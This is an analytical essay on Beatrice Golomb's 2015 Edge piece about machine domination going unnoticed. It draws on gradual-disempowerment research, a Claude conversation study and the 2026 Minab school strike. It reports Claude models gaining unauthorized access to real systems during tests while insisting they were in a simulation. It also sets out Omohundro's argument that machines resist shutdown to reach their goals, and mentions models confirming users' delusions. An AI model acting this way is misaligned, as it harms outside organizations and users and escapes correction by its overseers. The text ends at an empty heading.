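# Beatrice Golomb's 2015 Edge essay "Will We Recognize It When It Happens?"

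## The essay, its author and the question it answered

Beatrice Golomb, a professor of medicine at the University of California, San Diego, wrote "Will We Recognize It When It Happens?" for Edge.org, a website where the literary agent John Brockman asked scientists, writers and artists one question a year. The question for 2015 was "What do you think about machines that think?" Golomb's answer, about 680 words long, was one of 186 that Edge published that January. She argues that technology could come to dominate or destroy humanity without people noticing, and that this may have already begun.

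Golomb starts from superintelligence, meaning a machine intelligence far beyond human ability across most tasks. She writes that many paths lead there and that a drive for supremacy can be "affixed" to such an intelligence, which might then enslave or annihilate mankind. She does not claim that intelligence brings this drive by itself. She points out that computers overtook people at many tasks long ago, including some that evolution fitted people for. Her example is telling men's faces from women's, which she says computers were already doing better than people a quarter of a century earlier. She describes later inventions such as satellite navigation, drones and deep networks as pieces of a puzzle that, once connected, open many routes to domination or extermination. People might not notice this as it happens. Whenever computers master a new skill, people get used to it and raise the standard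 for computer "intelligence", and Golomb expects them to take each small encroachment on human territory for granted in the same way.

About a quarter of the way in, Golomb asks whether anyone has to wait for the future at all. She says the answer depends on definitions and lists four questions to settle: how far the machine's action must be from human input, how separate machine and man must be, whether there must be malice, and whether everyone must be killed or enslaved. She thinks the potential is clear even with the most demanding answers. The rest of the essay mostly assumes less demanding answers and looks at the present. She describes the multitudes who mine minerals, design devices, write programs, pass devices on to new caretakers or pay for them, and says a dispassionate onlooker could fairly ask which side is master and which is slave.

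She then turns to medicine, asserting that toxic chemicals and electromagnetic exposures from technology contribute substantially to oxidative stress (cell damage by reactive molecules that overwhelm the body's antioxidant defences), and so to diseases from cancer to autism. She suggests that people with unusually active brains suffer the most damage because their cells need the most energy. The rise of intelligent computers may therefore already have deprived humanity of some of its most intelligent members. She closes by acknowledging the familiar scenario in which a superintelligent technology chooses to kill or enslave people, and adds that technology may have similar effects in less obvious ways.

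The "it" of the title is machine domination, in which technology subjugates, displaces or destroys human beings. The text doesn't support reading "it" as the moment when a machine first thinks or wakes up, though a reader could easily do so because the essay appears in a collection about thinking machines. The verb "think" occurs once, when Golomb tells the reader to "think GPS, drones, deep networks". She never mentions consciousness or feeling in machines. When she applies the word "intelligence" to computers, she puts it in quotation marks and remarks that people keep shifting their standard for it. Her face example compares performance on a task and doesn't address what goes on inside the machine.

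Golomb comes closest to discussing a machine mind when she asks about malice. Anyone who required malice would need a way to tell a machine that plans harm from one that merely causes it, and Golomb doesn't offer one. The omission matters less because her claims about the present hold only if intention is unnecessary.

### What Brockman asked

Brockman's wording helps to explain how Golomb's essay could answer his question without addressing thinking. His prompt for Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) began with the philosophical debates of the 1980s over whether computers can "really" think, refer or be conscious. He wrote that those debates had led to new conversations about how to deal with the forms of AI that many people argue already exist. He cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom on superintelligence and the astronomer Martin Rees on "Our Final Hour", and quoted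 the physicist Stephen Hawking's recent warning that full artificial intelligence could end the human race.

He then asked what the machines themselves might be thinking about, whether they would want civil rights, and whether they have feelings. He also asked what government they would choose for people, and whether they and people would include one another in their circles of empathy. He told contributors not to discuss science fiction films or Alan Turing.

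That makes at least two questions, one about danger and one about minds, and contributors could pick; Golomb picked danger. Answers near hers on the page show the range. Moshe Hoffman, a research scientist at Harvard, took up civil rights in a satire in which machines consider it outrageous to take any machine offline but see nothing wrong in letting a disabled one run out of battery. His point was that one could predict such an odd moral code from individual incentives, but not from souls or the capacity for pain. The artist James Croak treated the fear of domination as a new form of the old dread of an all-powerful and angry God.

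The physicist Raphael Bousso uses probability to assess the danger from artificial intelligence. He assumes that humans are typical among intelligent beings and so are unlikely to be among the very first, just as a randomly chosen human has only a 0.1% chance of being among the first 0.1% of humans. If machines supplanted humanity and formed a much larger or longer-lived civilization, today's humans would be among the very first intelligent beings, so Bousso considers that future extremely unlikely. His argument depends entirely on the typicality assumption, which he acknowledges people sometimes question. Even if the assumption holds, he can exclude only a vast or lasting successor. He says that typicality cannot settle whether artificial intelligence will be the cause of humanity's end, and the less obvious dangers Golomb describes, in which technology wears people down, require no successor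 civilization.

The 186 responses came to 131,500 words, or about 700 each, so Golomb's is of ordinary length. Harper Perennial published the collection later in 2015 as *What to Think About Machines That Think*, with her essay on pages 533 to 535, close to the end. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who also contributed, wrote on his blog that the contributors had not seen one another's responses before submitting, and he called the variety of views fascinating (Omohundro (2015), *Edge Essay*). Similar answers were therefore not replies to each other.

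### Contributors who did ask about machine thought

In *The Umwelt of the Unanswerable*, Maria Popova (2015), who writes the website Brain Pickings, takes up the question that Golomb's title seems to raise. She argues that thinking is more than computation because it includes contemplation, which leads to imagination. Imagination raises the real toward an ideal, which requires some moral sense of what is ideal, and morality requires consciousness. She concludes that whether machines will ever truly think depends on whether they will ever become conscious.

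She then looks at how well people have judged such things before. Descartes took animals for automata. Today prominent scientists have signed a declaration that nonhuman animals are conscious, and experimenters have reported moral behavior in rats. If machines do come to think, Popova expects their ideals to differ from human ones, and she concludes that the limits of human thought will decide whether people recognize what the machines do as thinking. Her argument is in some tension with itself, because she first sets a bar modelled closely on human inner life and then warns that people have a history of setting the bar that way.

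In *Don't Be A Chauvinist About Thinking*, Tania Lombrozo, a psychologist at Berkeley, challenges the unspoken use of adult humans as the standard for what counts as thinking. She observes that psychology has had to unlearn this standard. Cultural psychologists challenged the idea that Western adults are a privileged population for studying human thought, while others studied animals and infants who can't yet speak.

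Lombrozo sees two errors to avoid with machines. One is to count only adult human thinking as real thinking, as critics sometimes do when they dismiss a computer system for relying on brute force. The other is to take present computers as the model and regard thinking as something a self-contained, emotionless unit does. People think partly with their emotions, sometimes to good effect, and they hand over part of the work to experts and gadgets. She places the best account somewhere between these two views but does not say exactly where, so she too offers no test. Still, her view implies that a critic who grants that a program solves a problem but denies that it thinks should explain why the method disqualifies it.

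In a companion piece for the NPR blog 13.7, *Is There Something Uncanny About Machines That Can Think?*, Lombrozo adds a guess about why people resist. Robots that look almost human make people uneasy, an effect known as the uncanny valley, and she suspects that almost-human thinking has a similar but more existential effect because it threatens the belief that human thought is unique. Christopher Chabris, another psychologist in the collection, offers a different explanation in *Why Is It Hard To Think About Thinking Machines?* (2015). He argues that people have a "Theory of Mind", the capacity to keep track of what others know and believe, but no matching "Theory of Machine", so they understand thinking machines as though they were people. He points to chess computers, which beat humans by playing in an entirely different way.

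In *"Naches" from our Machines*, the complexity scientist Samuel Arbesman (2015) is more interested in how people ought to feel about an alien intelligence than in whether they would recognize it. He notes that computers already remember more and calculate faster than people do, and are free of some human irrationalities, so thinking machines might be both very smart and very strange. He expects many people to call such machines monsters. He recommends *naches*, Yiddish for the pride and joy that parents take in a child's achievements. A programmer can feel it for software that composes music the programmer could never have written, and everyone else can feel it the way fans take pride in a team's wins.

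Arbesman says that people are grateful for the iPhone and the Internet without fully knowing how they work, and that they could welcome thinking machines in the same spirit. Golomb starts from much the same fact, that people settle comfortably into technology, but it worries her because people who have settled in have stopped keeping watch. When Arbesman compares thinking machines to children, he also assumes that the machines' success does not come at their makers' expense, which Golomb doubts.

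### Golomb's work and the fate of the essay

Golomb had more experience of AI than her title suggests. According to her *Curriculum Vitae*, she took a degree in physics at the University of Southern California in 1979, a doctorate in biology at UC San Diego in 1988, with a thesis on how the visual system processes motion, and a medical degree in 1989. She then spent 1989–90 as a postdoctoral fellow in the Computational Neurobiology Laboratory of the Salk Institute. During that time and the few years after it, she worked on neural networks, programs that learn a task from examples by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units. These included networks for reading facial movements, for identifying patients with dementia from recordings of their brain waves, and for telling men's faces from women's. The last of these, SexNet, is close to the example in her essay, though she does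 not tell the reader so.

By the time the last of these papers appeared, in 1996, she had finished her hospital residency and moved into medical research. She has since studied the side effects of drugs, especially cholesterol-lowering statins, and chronic illness in veterans of the 1991 Gulf War. Her Edge biography lists research methods, oxidative stress and cell energy as the themes that unite her work, and does not mention neural networks. The essay reflects her background in both fields, opening with an example from computer science and ending with a medical hypothesis.

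Golomb does not seem to have returned to the subject. Her *Curriculum Vitae* lists publications and talks up to November 2025, and none after the Edge essay is about artificial intelligence. Two of her later papers appeared in the journal *Neural Computation*, but both are medical: one is a trial of a supplement in Gulf War veterans, and the other concerns the unexplained illness of American diplomats.

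No one appears to have published a reply to Golomb's essay. Newspapers that printed selections from the answers chose other contributors. *El Mundo* in Madrid, for example, chose Bostrom, the philosopher Daniel Dennett, the physicist Frank Wilczek and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The reviews and articles that Edge excerpted on its news page over the next three years don't mention Golomb. There were 186 short pieces, several of them by Nobel laureates and founders of AI companies, so most probably received little attention, and the lack of response to hers is not evidence about the quality of her argument.

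In November 2015, Rob Bensinger compiled *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. He excerpted 32 essays from the collection but left out Golomb's because he included only computer scientists and software engineers. He added that psychology and neuroscience were also highly relevant and that he did not mean to rank the professions. One of the 32 essays was by Terrence Sejnowski, who had built SexNet with Golomb. Sejnowski recalled that after a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people trained with chess programs and the general level of play rose. He predicted that such "cognitive appliances" would make humans smarter. Golomb wondered whether the same quarter-century of progress was already harming the most gifted people.

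## Would people notice machines gaining control?

Golomb makes her argument about unnoticed change in two short paragraphs of her answer on Edge. Step by step, it runs:

1. Machines overtake people at one task after another.
2. After each advance people get used to the new ability and raise the standard for computer "intelligence".
3. People take each small loss of control for granted in the same way.
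4. So machines could come to dominate people without anyone noticing.

The argument depends mostly on its third step, which Golomb supports only by analogy with the second. She claims only that the march toward supremacy "may" go unnoticed, a much easier claim to support than that it probably will.

### The face example

Golomb's only example of the first step is telling men's faces from women's, a task at which she writes that computers "bested us". The date and the task both match her own 1990 work on SexNet.

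*SEXNET* describes identifying sex from faces as a task that people do well without being able to say how. Beards and makeup help, but people can do it without such cues and sometimes override them. Nobody could write down a simple rule for doing it, which made the task a good test for a program that learns from examples.

They had 90 pictures of faces, each sampled at 30 by 30 points, so each face became 900 numbers. That is a lot of numbers to learn from with only 90 examples, and they used two networks in turn. The first had 900 inputs, 40 units in the middle and 900 outputs, and it was trained to reproduce its input picture at the output. The training method, backpropagation, works out how much each connection contributed to the error and adjusts it to reduce the error. Because the whole picture had to pass through the 40 middle units, their activity came to summarize the face in 40 numbers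 instead of 900. The second network, SexNet itself, learned to produce 1 for a man and 0 for a woman from those 40 numbers.

SexNet's average error was 8.1%, and people's was 11.6%, a difference of about three faces out of 90. *Sex with Support Vector Machines*, a later paper by Moghaddam and Yang on the same task, reports that the human figure came from five people.

That is too little evidence to support "bested". If each face counts as an independent trial, an error rate of 8.1% on 90 faces has a 95% margin of error of nearly six percentage points, so SexNet's true rate could easily have been as bad as the human average. There were also only five judges, and a different five might have closed the gap. Moghaddam and Yang complain that most earlier studies used too few faces for their results to have much statistical significance. Golomb was more careful in the 1990 paper than in the essay.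 She and her colleagues wrote there that the network performed "as well as humans" on this set, and that some of its mistakes resembled human ones.

People did better in a 1993 experiment that Hast describes in *Sex Classification of Face Images using Embedded Prototype Subspace Classifiers*. They judged faces with the hair hidden under swimming caps and got 96% right, while a computer using the geometry of the face got about 94%. The pictures differed from SexNet's, so the results can't be compared directly, but the human error rate is clearly not fixed at 11.6%.

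Machines have since improved. In 2000 Moghaddam and Yang reduced the error to 3.4% on 1,755 photographs shrunk to 21 by 12 pixels, with almost no hair showing. In 2023 Hast reported accuracy above 98% on several collections of photographs, though some earlier systems in the same review were only 85 to 91% accurate on other collections.

Golomb's first premise still holds, because it doesn't depend on faces. Computers have plainly overtaken people at many tasks, and at more of them now than in 2015. Her example also supports her argument in a way she doesn't mention, because it is hard to name the year in which computers became better than people at telling the sex of a face. Researchers used different pictures and judges, and the error rates fell gradually.

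### From a changed word to a lost power

Even if people move the standard for "intelligence" whenever a computer reaches it, someone who decides after a computer wins at chess that chess never needed intelligence still knows that the computer won. To miss a loss of power, people would have to forget or overlook what happened, or at least fail to understand what the events mean together. Golomb gives no evidence that redefining intelligence leads to that.

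A machine can also outperform people without controlling them, as a pocket calculator does at arithmetic. SexNet may have judged faces as well as five people did, but its answers could affect nobody until someone used them to control a door or a payment. Golomb moves from computers' abilities to their encroachment on human territory without discussing the step in between, when people choose to let the machine's answer stand. That step tends to leave visible signs, such as the purchase of a system, a lost job, or a bank customer who can't get a loan and finds no person to complain to. People can ignore a computer's win at chess because it doesn't affect them, but they have good reason to pay attention when someone loses a job.

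A decent reply, though Golomb doesn't spell it out, is that visible effects give a warning only if someone adds them up. Suppose a company first lets software sort job applications by date, then lets it rank them by quality, then reject the bottom half, and then pick the shortlist, with a manager signing off on the result at every stage. Employees can see each change, but no single change is the moment when the software took over hiring, and the manager may sincerely deny that it ever did. If thousands of firms and public offices do the same, each at its own pace, there may be no threshold for anyone to notice.

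This reply works only if "unnoticed" is read fairly loosely. The employees in the example see what is going on and don't mind, which is usually what taking something for granted means. That is much easier to believe than a whole society failing to see the changes at all, and it is probably the best way to read Golomb.

The Swiss writer Rolf Dobelli, another contributor to the collection, thought people might miss the danger for a different reason. They might not recognize an onslaught by "alien" thinking because they wouldn't know what to look for, whereas Golomb's concern is that people have lived with the technology for years and stopped looking. A better understanding of how machines reason would help with Dobelli's problem but do little for Golomb's. For that, people would need some record of what they used to decide for themselves.

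### Gradual disempowerment

Ten years after Golomb's essay, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) made a much fuller argument that humans could lose control slowly. It doesn't cite Golomb, and there is no sign that her essay influenced it. The forerunners it names include the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who described a "slow-rolling catastrophe" in 2019, and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who proposed that many separate AI harms could accumulate until society collapses.

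"Gradual Disempowerment" describes how humans could lose influence through many small transfers of work and decisions to AI, without a sudden seizure of power. It gives two reasons why economies, cultures and states serve people at least roughly. One is that people deliberately influence them through actions such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The other, which the paper suggests may matter more, is that these systems have always needed people to run. A government that needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers has to keep them reasonably healthy and willing. AI that could do the work instead would weaken this protection, which people find hard to appreciate because nobody has ever lived without it.

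In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labor's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. People earn money through their work and spend it on what they want. As AI takes over the work, workers earn less and their wants matter less to the economy. Firms that insist on strict human oversight fall behind firms that don't. Once people expect a kind of job to disappear, they stop training for it, which gives employers even more reason to automate.

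The usual economic figures may give little warning. Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario in which wages rise early and collapse before automation is complete. They think the economy could look healthy by traditional measures even as people lost their say in it. Pay and growth would look good at first, which is presumably when changing course would be easiest.

Kulveit and colleagues note that ideas and customs have always needed people to hold them and pass them on. An ideology that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. That limit no longer holds if AI systems write, select and pass on much of what circulates. People might not feel any loss. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider distribution than before, while their cultures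 remain marginal in the states around them.

They compare a government that lived on AI profits to the governments of countries that live on oil revenue. Those governments depend less on taxes, and so less on their citizens, and they can buy the loyalty of the elites and the army. If AI also did the policing, there would be no officers to refuse an order, and the government might predict protests and stop them before they grew. Elections could continue while politicians asked AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them.

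Kulveit and colleagues think that when a healthy state rescues a failing economy, it often just moves the problem from the economy to the state. If the government taxes AI firms and pays everyone an income, people keep their purchasing power but now depend on a government that no longer needs them.

All this explains why people would hand over control, which Golomb's argument did not. Each transfer benefits those who make it, and those who refuse lose ground to those who don't. Kulveit and colleagues also ask whether people would notice and coordinate to stop the process, and they answer "Not necessarily." Their explanation is mostly about coordination. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the profit on influencing policy and public opinion, and a country that holds back risks falling behind its rivals. On this account, the public could lose control even if it were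 fully alert, though inattention would make things worse.

### Resistance as an objection

Jedlička (2026), of the Institute of Philosophy at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, treats people as onlookers while technology drives events. Their feedback loops all make the danger worse. Yet people have resisted new technology before. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters in the early 1830s broke threshing machines. Jedlička sees an early version of such resistance today in hunger strikes against advanced AI, attempts to sabotage systems by poisoning their training data, and union action by writers who demanded rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organize than weavers were.

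Jedlička more or less reverses Golomb's picture, suggesting that people could react to very powerful AI before it arrives. People act on what they believe about a technology, just as customers who think a bank is failing can make it fail by withdrawing their money. The mere expectation of such AI could therefore set off a political upheaval, a "social singularity". People might also react to the wrong thing, since whom the public blames for a round of layoffs matters more politically than whether AI really caused it.

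Kulveit and colleagues expect disempowerment to be global and permanent. Jedlička objects that the European Union, China and the United States have such different laws and institutions that AI will spread through them at different speeds and along different paths. If that is right, it also bears on Golomb's worry, because people in a country that had given up a great deal of control could see the difference by looking at one that hadn't.

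If Golomb means that nobody will see what is happening, the loud objections some people already make are strong evidence against her. They are weaker evidence against Kulveit and colleagues, who need only show that objecting fails. Jedlička grants that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived and that current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI. A loom is also much easier to see than a habit of asking a chatbot what to do. Kulveit and colleagues do consider sources of resistance, including regulation, redistribution, democratic reform and protest, and give reasons why each might not hold. The disagreement is over whether organized opposition would grow faster than the incentives to adopt AI, and analogies with looms can't settle that.

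### Measuring disempowerment in actual use

Measuring slow change could make it easier to notice. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP as a category separate from labor and capital, and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make. They would also track how much widely consumed content people still create, and how complex legislation is, as a rough sign of whether citizens can follow it. Yearly figures would most directly address Golomb's fear that each step will seem normal, but they would be difficult to compile. In the hiring example, a statistician would have to decide whether to count the decision as human because the manager signed it.

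*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is a narrower study, based on 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two had worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

The researchers consider a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that the person holds false beliefs about it, makes value judgments that aren't truly their own, or acts against their own values. Transcripts seldom show what someone really values, so the researchers mostly rated each conversation's potential for disempowerment. A conversation had this potential if, for example, Claude confirmed a user's delusion, a user asked Claude to judge whether he was a good person, or a user had Claude write every message to a romantic partner.

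One Claude model screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. It kept almost 90% of the conversations that should have gone through. A stronger model graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each measure. When the researchers checked these grades against human ratings, over 95% were within one level, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

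Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The researchers point out that at 100 million conversations a day, this would be about 76,000 daily. They also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude wrote. They found actual distortion of beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of actions in 0.018%, roughly 720 and 270 conversations in the sample. These are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets taking Claude's advice has little reason to go back and say so.

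About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential on some measure, compared with about 5% on health and under 1% on software development.

Two other results, both from conversations on which users chose to give feedback, bear more directly on whether people notice. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, so many of them liked what they were getting at the time. Some later felt differently and told Claude "it wasn't me" about messages they had sent. Conversations with at least moderate potential also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't claim to know why. The mix of users who give feedback may have changed, or users may have come to trust AI more.

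This is good evidence that people can hand over judgment without minding. It is much weaker evidence about society as a whole, because the researchers looked at single conversations and set aside changes that leave a person's beliefs and values intact. For example, they don't count someone who has GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars as disempowered, whereas Golomb listed GPS among the pieces from which domination might come. Software development made up about 40% of the conversations and had one of the lowest rates. A programmer who gave Claude the whole job and got exactly what they wanted would normally receive a grade of "none". Yet the steady transfer of such work to AI is central to what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

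## What would count as domination by machines

Golomb's four questions about the definition of machine domination are, in the order she gives them on Edge:

1. How many steps removed must human input be before the technology is to blame?
2. How clear must the gap between machine and man be?
3. Must "malice prepense", an old legal term for harm planned in advance, drive humanity's destruction or subjugation?
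4. Must the machines kill or enslave everyone?

The strict reading of machine domination imposes all four conditions, and a relaxed reading drops some or all of them.

| Condition | Strict reading | Relaxed reading | Golomb's examples for the relaxed reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human input | The machine acts far removed from human input | A person may be directly at the controls | The finger on the "button" |
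| Separation | No fusion or collusion between people and computers | Devices that people wear or have inside them count | Pacemakers, GPS ankle bracelets, explosive belts, smallpox |
| Malice | The machine plans the harm | The harm may be a side effect | People who spend their lives servicing technology; illness from chemicals and electromagnetic exposure |
| Extent | All of mankind dies | Harm to some people is enough | None under its own number |

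Golomb also numbers her relaxed answers, but gives only three. She doesn't discuss the fourth condition separately, although everything she says about the present assumes that harm to some people is enough to meet it. Her strict version of that condition is also narrower than her question, because she asks about killing or enslaving everyone but then requires a massacre.

Even on the strict reading, Golomb writes, "The potential remains clear." She gives no argument for this. Her puzzle of inventions comes closest, but a piece such as the drone supplies only the means to kill. The strict reading also requires a machine that plans to kill everyone and does so without human accomplices.

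"Potential" is a weak word, and it may be enough for Golomb that nothing rules the outcome out. Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, warns that disaster scenarios are easy to imagine. His example is an evil genius who releases an army of robots. The genius would need a thirst for pointless mass murder, technical brilliance and a team of loyal, silent accomplices, and the plot would have to survive blunders and bad luck. Each requirement makes the whole scenario less likely. Golomb's four conditions have the same effect on hers, though they aren't independent, since a machine that could plan a massacre could probably also act without much human input.

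### Where the motive would come from

Golomb's opening sentence refers to a "supremacy imperative" that can be "affixed" to a superintelligence. Pinker could accept the word "affixed", because he defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal and says the goal itself comes from somewhere else. He thinks people who expect clever machines to depose their masters are projecting "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Human despots got their ambitions from natural selection in one species of primate, and machines have no such history.

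Omohundro (2015), in *2014—A Turning Point in AI And Robotics*, also holds that goals are separable from reasoning, but he finds this alarming. If any goal can be combined with any degree of intelligence, someone can give a useful system a harmful goal, and he points out that goals such as seizing resources or destroying other agents are easy to specify.

Omohundro also thinks a machine could become dangerous without anyone giving it such a goal. Most systems will achieve their goals better if they prevent people from turning them off, gain more computing power and money, and copy themselves. He calls these subgoals "rational drives". On his blog, Self-Aware Systems, he gives the example of a robot whose goal is to play good chess. It can't play when it is off, so it has a reason to stay on even if it doesn't hate people or want to rule them.

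If Omohundro is right, part of what Golomb calls a supremacy imperative could follow from an innocent goal and would not need to be "affixed". Pinker considers a machine that pursues one of its goals, such as getting energy, at the expense of human safety. He replies that this could happen only if AI arrived faster than engineers could design precautions, and he expects slow progress "with humans wielding the screwdriver at every stage". His reply concerns timing and does not answer Omohundro's reasoning about subgoals. Omohundro himself rejects the fear that intelligent systems will become impossible to control, because even they must obey the laws of physics and mathematics, and he wants software whose security people can prove.

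Golomb's phrase also raises a problem for her own strict reading, because somebody has to do the affixing. If a person does it, the disaster begins with human input, and whether it still counts as the machine's doing depends on how many steps came afterwards.

### Human input and the Minab strike

Golomb's relaxed answer to her first question allows for a person directly at the controls. By that standard, nuclear weapons already gave technology the power to destroy humanity. Golomb observes that even before modern digital technology, people worried about who might launch them, and she mentions the lyrics of the satirist Tom Lehrer. It would be odd, though, to say that a missile dominates the people it kills when a president ordered the launch.

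Cases in between are harder. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a US airstrike hit a primary school in the city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission reported that 157 people had died, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). American forces were using the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines intelligence and recommends targets. By 26 November the Pentagon had still not released the findings of its inquiry, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Most of what is known about Maven's part therefore comes from unnamed officials.

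According to EconoTimes's summary, Bloomberg's sources said that military records still listed the school as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility. Maven then included it among the sites it recommended for the first day, and some personnel trusted its recommendations too much. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered the attack. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision.

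Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* gives a different account. Former military leaders told its reporters that planners would have chosen a fixed site like the Revolutionary Guard complex in Minab in advance, from intelligence and satellite images, and that AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets. They were describing how the military usually works. But Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials said the Pentagon had used Maven in this war to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons.

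Both accounts may be partly right. A person could have entered the site in a database years earlier, and Maven could then have moved it onto the list for the first day. In either case, the record was out of date. Three sources told CNN that officials had repeatedly been warned to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

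On the strict reading, the Minab strike was not domination by a machine, because people kept the old record and ignored the warnings, and a person probably approved the strike. On the relaxed reading it qualifies, but so does the 1988 downing of an Iranian airliner by the American warship *Vincennes*, which killed 290 people. O'Connor notes that there was essentially no AI then and that investigators blamed an overwhelmed crew.

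The number of steps between a person and the missile may have been much the same in both cases, but AI changes how much a person contributes at each step. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, argue that such systems leave human operators in place, but that the operators increasingly approve the system's output instead of examining the intelligence behind it. The military had required analysts to revalidate targets every three to five years, but a former analyst said many records had gone much longer without review. Maven didn't create that problem, but Woodcock and Dorsey think AI turned old errors into operational decisions faster and left less time to catch them.

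American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds. Many people could share the checking, but Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review each target. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, thought it mattered more whether anyone checks the answer afterwards than whether a human or a machine decides. Golomb could have asked whether the person at the last step had the time and information to refuse. If a person did press the button at Minab, they may well have lacked one or the other.

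Golomb's question is also about blame, which is harder to assign when there are more steps. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude models. Amnesty International USA complained that the head of Anthropic didn't know whether the software had helped select targets and pointed to an unnamed human who made the final decisions. Woodcock and Dorsey hold that people remain legally responsible, but that tracing who knew what becomes harder.

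### Wearables, implants and smallpox

Golomb's second question is about the boundary between people and machines. She mentions glasses, ear trumpets, smartwatches and the running blades of the athlete Oscar Pistorius, then devices inside the body, such as pacemakers and cochlear implants. Some people don't choose their devices, as with microchips for locating children and GPS ankle bracelets.

She then goes much further, counting an explosive belt as a wearable and the smallpox that colonists deliberately spread among Native Americans as an implantable. These extreme cases show how little remains of the idea of domination by machines once the boundary is removed. The wearer of an explosive belt decides to kill, and the belt supplies the force. Smallpox is a virus that nobody designed. In both examples, people set out to destroy other people, which they could also do by poisoning a well.

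The ankle bracelet suits Golomb's purpose better, because it restricts the person who wears it. But a court decides where the wearer may go and uses the device to monitor them, so if anyone controls the wearer, it is the court.

Domination needs two parties, which is also a problem for Golomb's view that fusion makes domination easier to find. It would be strange to say that a cochlear implant rules the person who hears through it. If people and machines merged completely, there might be no separate machine left to be the master. A merger could be bad for other reasons, for example if the company that made the implants could switch them off, but then the company would be in control.

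### Malice and recklessness

Golomb offers two possibilities for the third condition. Either technology "premeditates" humanity's death, decline or subjugation, or the downfall is "epiphenomenal", a side effect. Machines in 2026 have behaved in ways that fit neither description very well.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had instructions to find a hidden piece of information in what they were told was a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet.

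Anthropic found no malice in Golomb's sense. The models never pursued anything beyond the exercise, and they did not try to hide what they had done. Anthropic did find recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a task. It also found biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. One model repeatedly stated that its surroundings were simulated despite strong signs that they were real.

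To find out how much such beliefs mattered, the researchers reran the models from points in the test records with the evidence changed. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model that had insisted it was in a simulation acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A second model had stopped during the original test once it realized that its target was real, but it carried on in most of the reruns. A third had known from the start that it was attacking a real company and assumed that the exercise allowed this. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack.

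One could test for malice in roughly this way, without knowing whether a machine has a mind, by changing what it has reason to believe about the harm and seeing whether its behavior changes. One limit of the method is that Anthropic was examining its own models, although it had also arranged for METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate. Anthropic had originally described the incidents as closer to operational failures, and later admitted that it had relied too much on what the models said they believed.

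Recklessness falls between Golomb's two possibilities. The harm wasn't the purpose, but it also wasn't an automatic byproduct like car exhaust, which no instruction can stop. Whether the system was reckless or malicious mattered little to the organizations affected, but it matters a great deal for preventing the next incident. A reckless system may stop when it gets clear enough information, while a malicious one would use the same information to do more damage.

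The incidents also bear on Pinker's confidence that engineers would include safeguards. He thought it bizarre to suppose they would not, and compared the common sense required to that behind table saws and food processors. Anthropic believes that an ordinary precaution, proper isolation from the internet, would have prevented all four incidents. That precaution was missing, and models worked for between 10 and 34 hours at a time without a person operating them.

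### Dropping all four conditions

If all four conditions are dropped, almost any harmful tool counts. A kitchen knife would qualify, even though someone holds it, it works as an extension of the hand, it has no intentions and it injures only some people. Domination by technology would then have begun in the Stone Age, and the thesis would apply as much to flint tools as to superintelligence, so it would no longer be specifically about thinking machines.

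Golomb asked whether anyone has to wait for the future, and she set out to show that the answer depends on the definition. She could fairly reply that the knife supports this point. But she ends with a warning that technology may be bringing about humanity's death or enslavement "as we speak". If the definition implies that this has been happening for as long as people have made tools, it gives no reason for new alarm.

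Two of the four conditions can be dropped. Malice adds little, since a machine that ruled people with indifference would still rule them. Not everyone has to suffer either, because a conqueror who enslaves half a country has dominated it. The other two conditions, separation from people and control over decisions, have to stay in some form. Without any separation there is no second party, and if people make every decision that matters, the technology is only a tool that some people use against others. On this middle reading, a machine must be distinct from the people it affects and must itself determine a good part of what happens to them. Minab might meet that standard if Maven's recommendations replaced human judgment, but the published evidence doesn't show whether they did.

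### Serving a machine and obeying it

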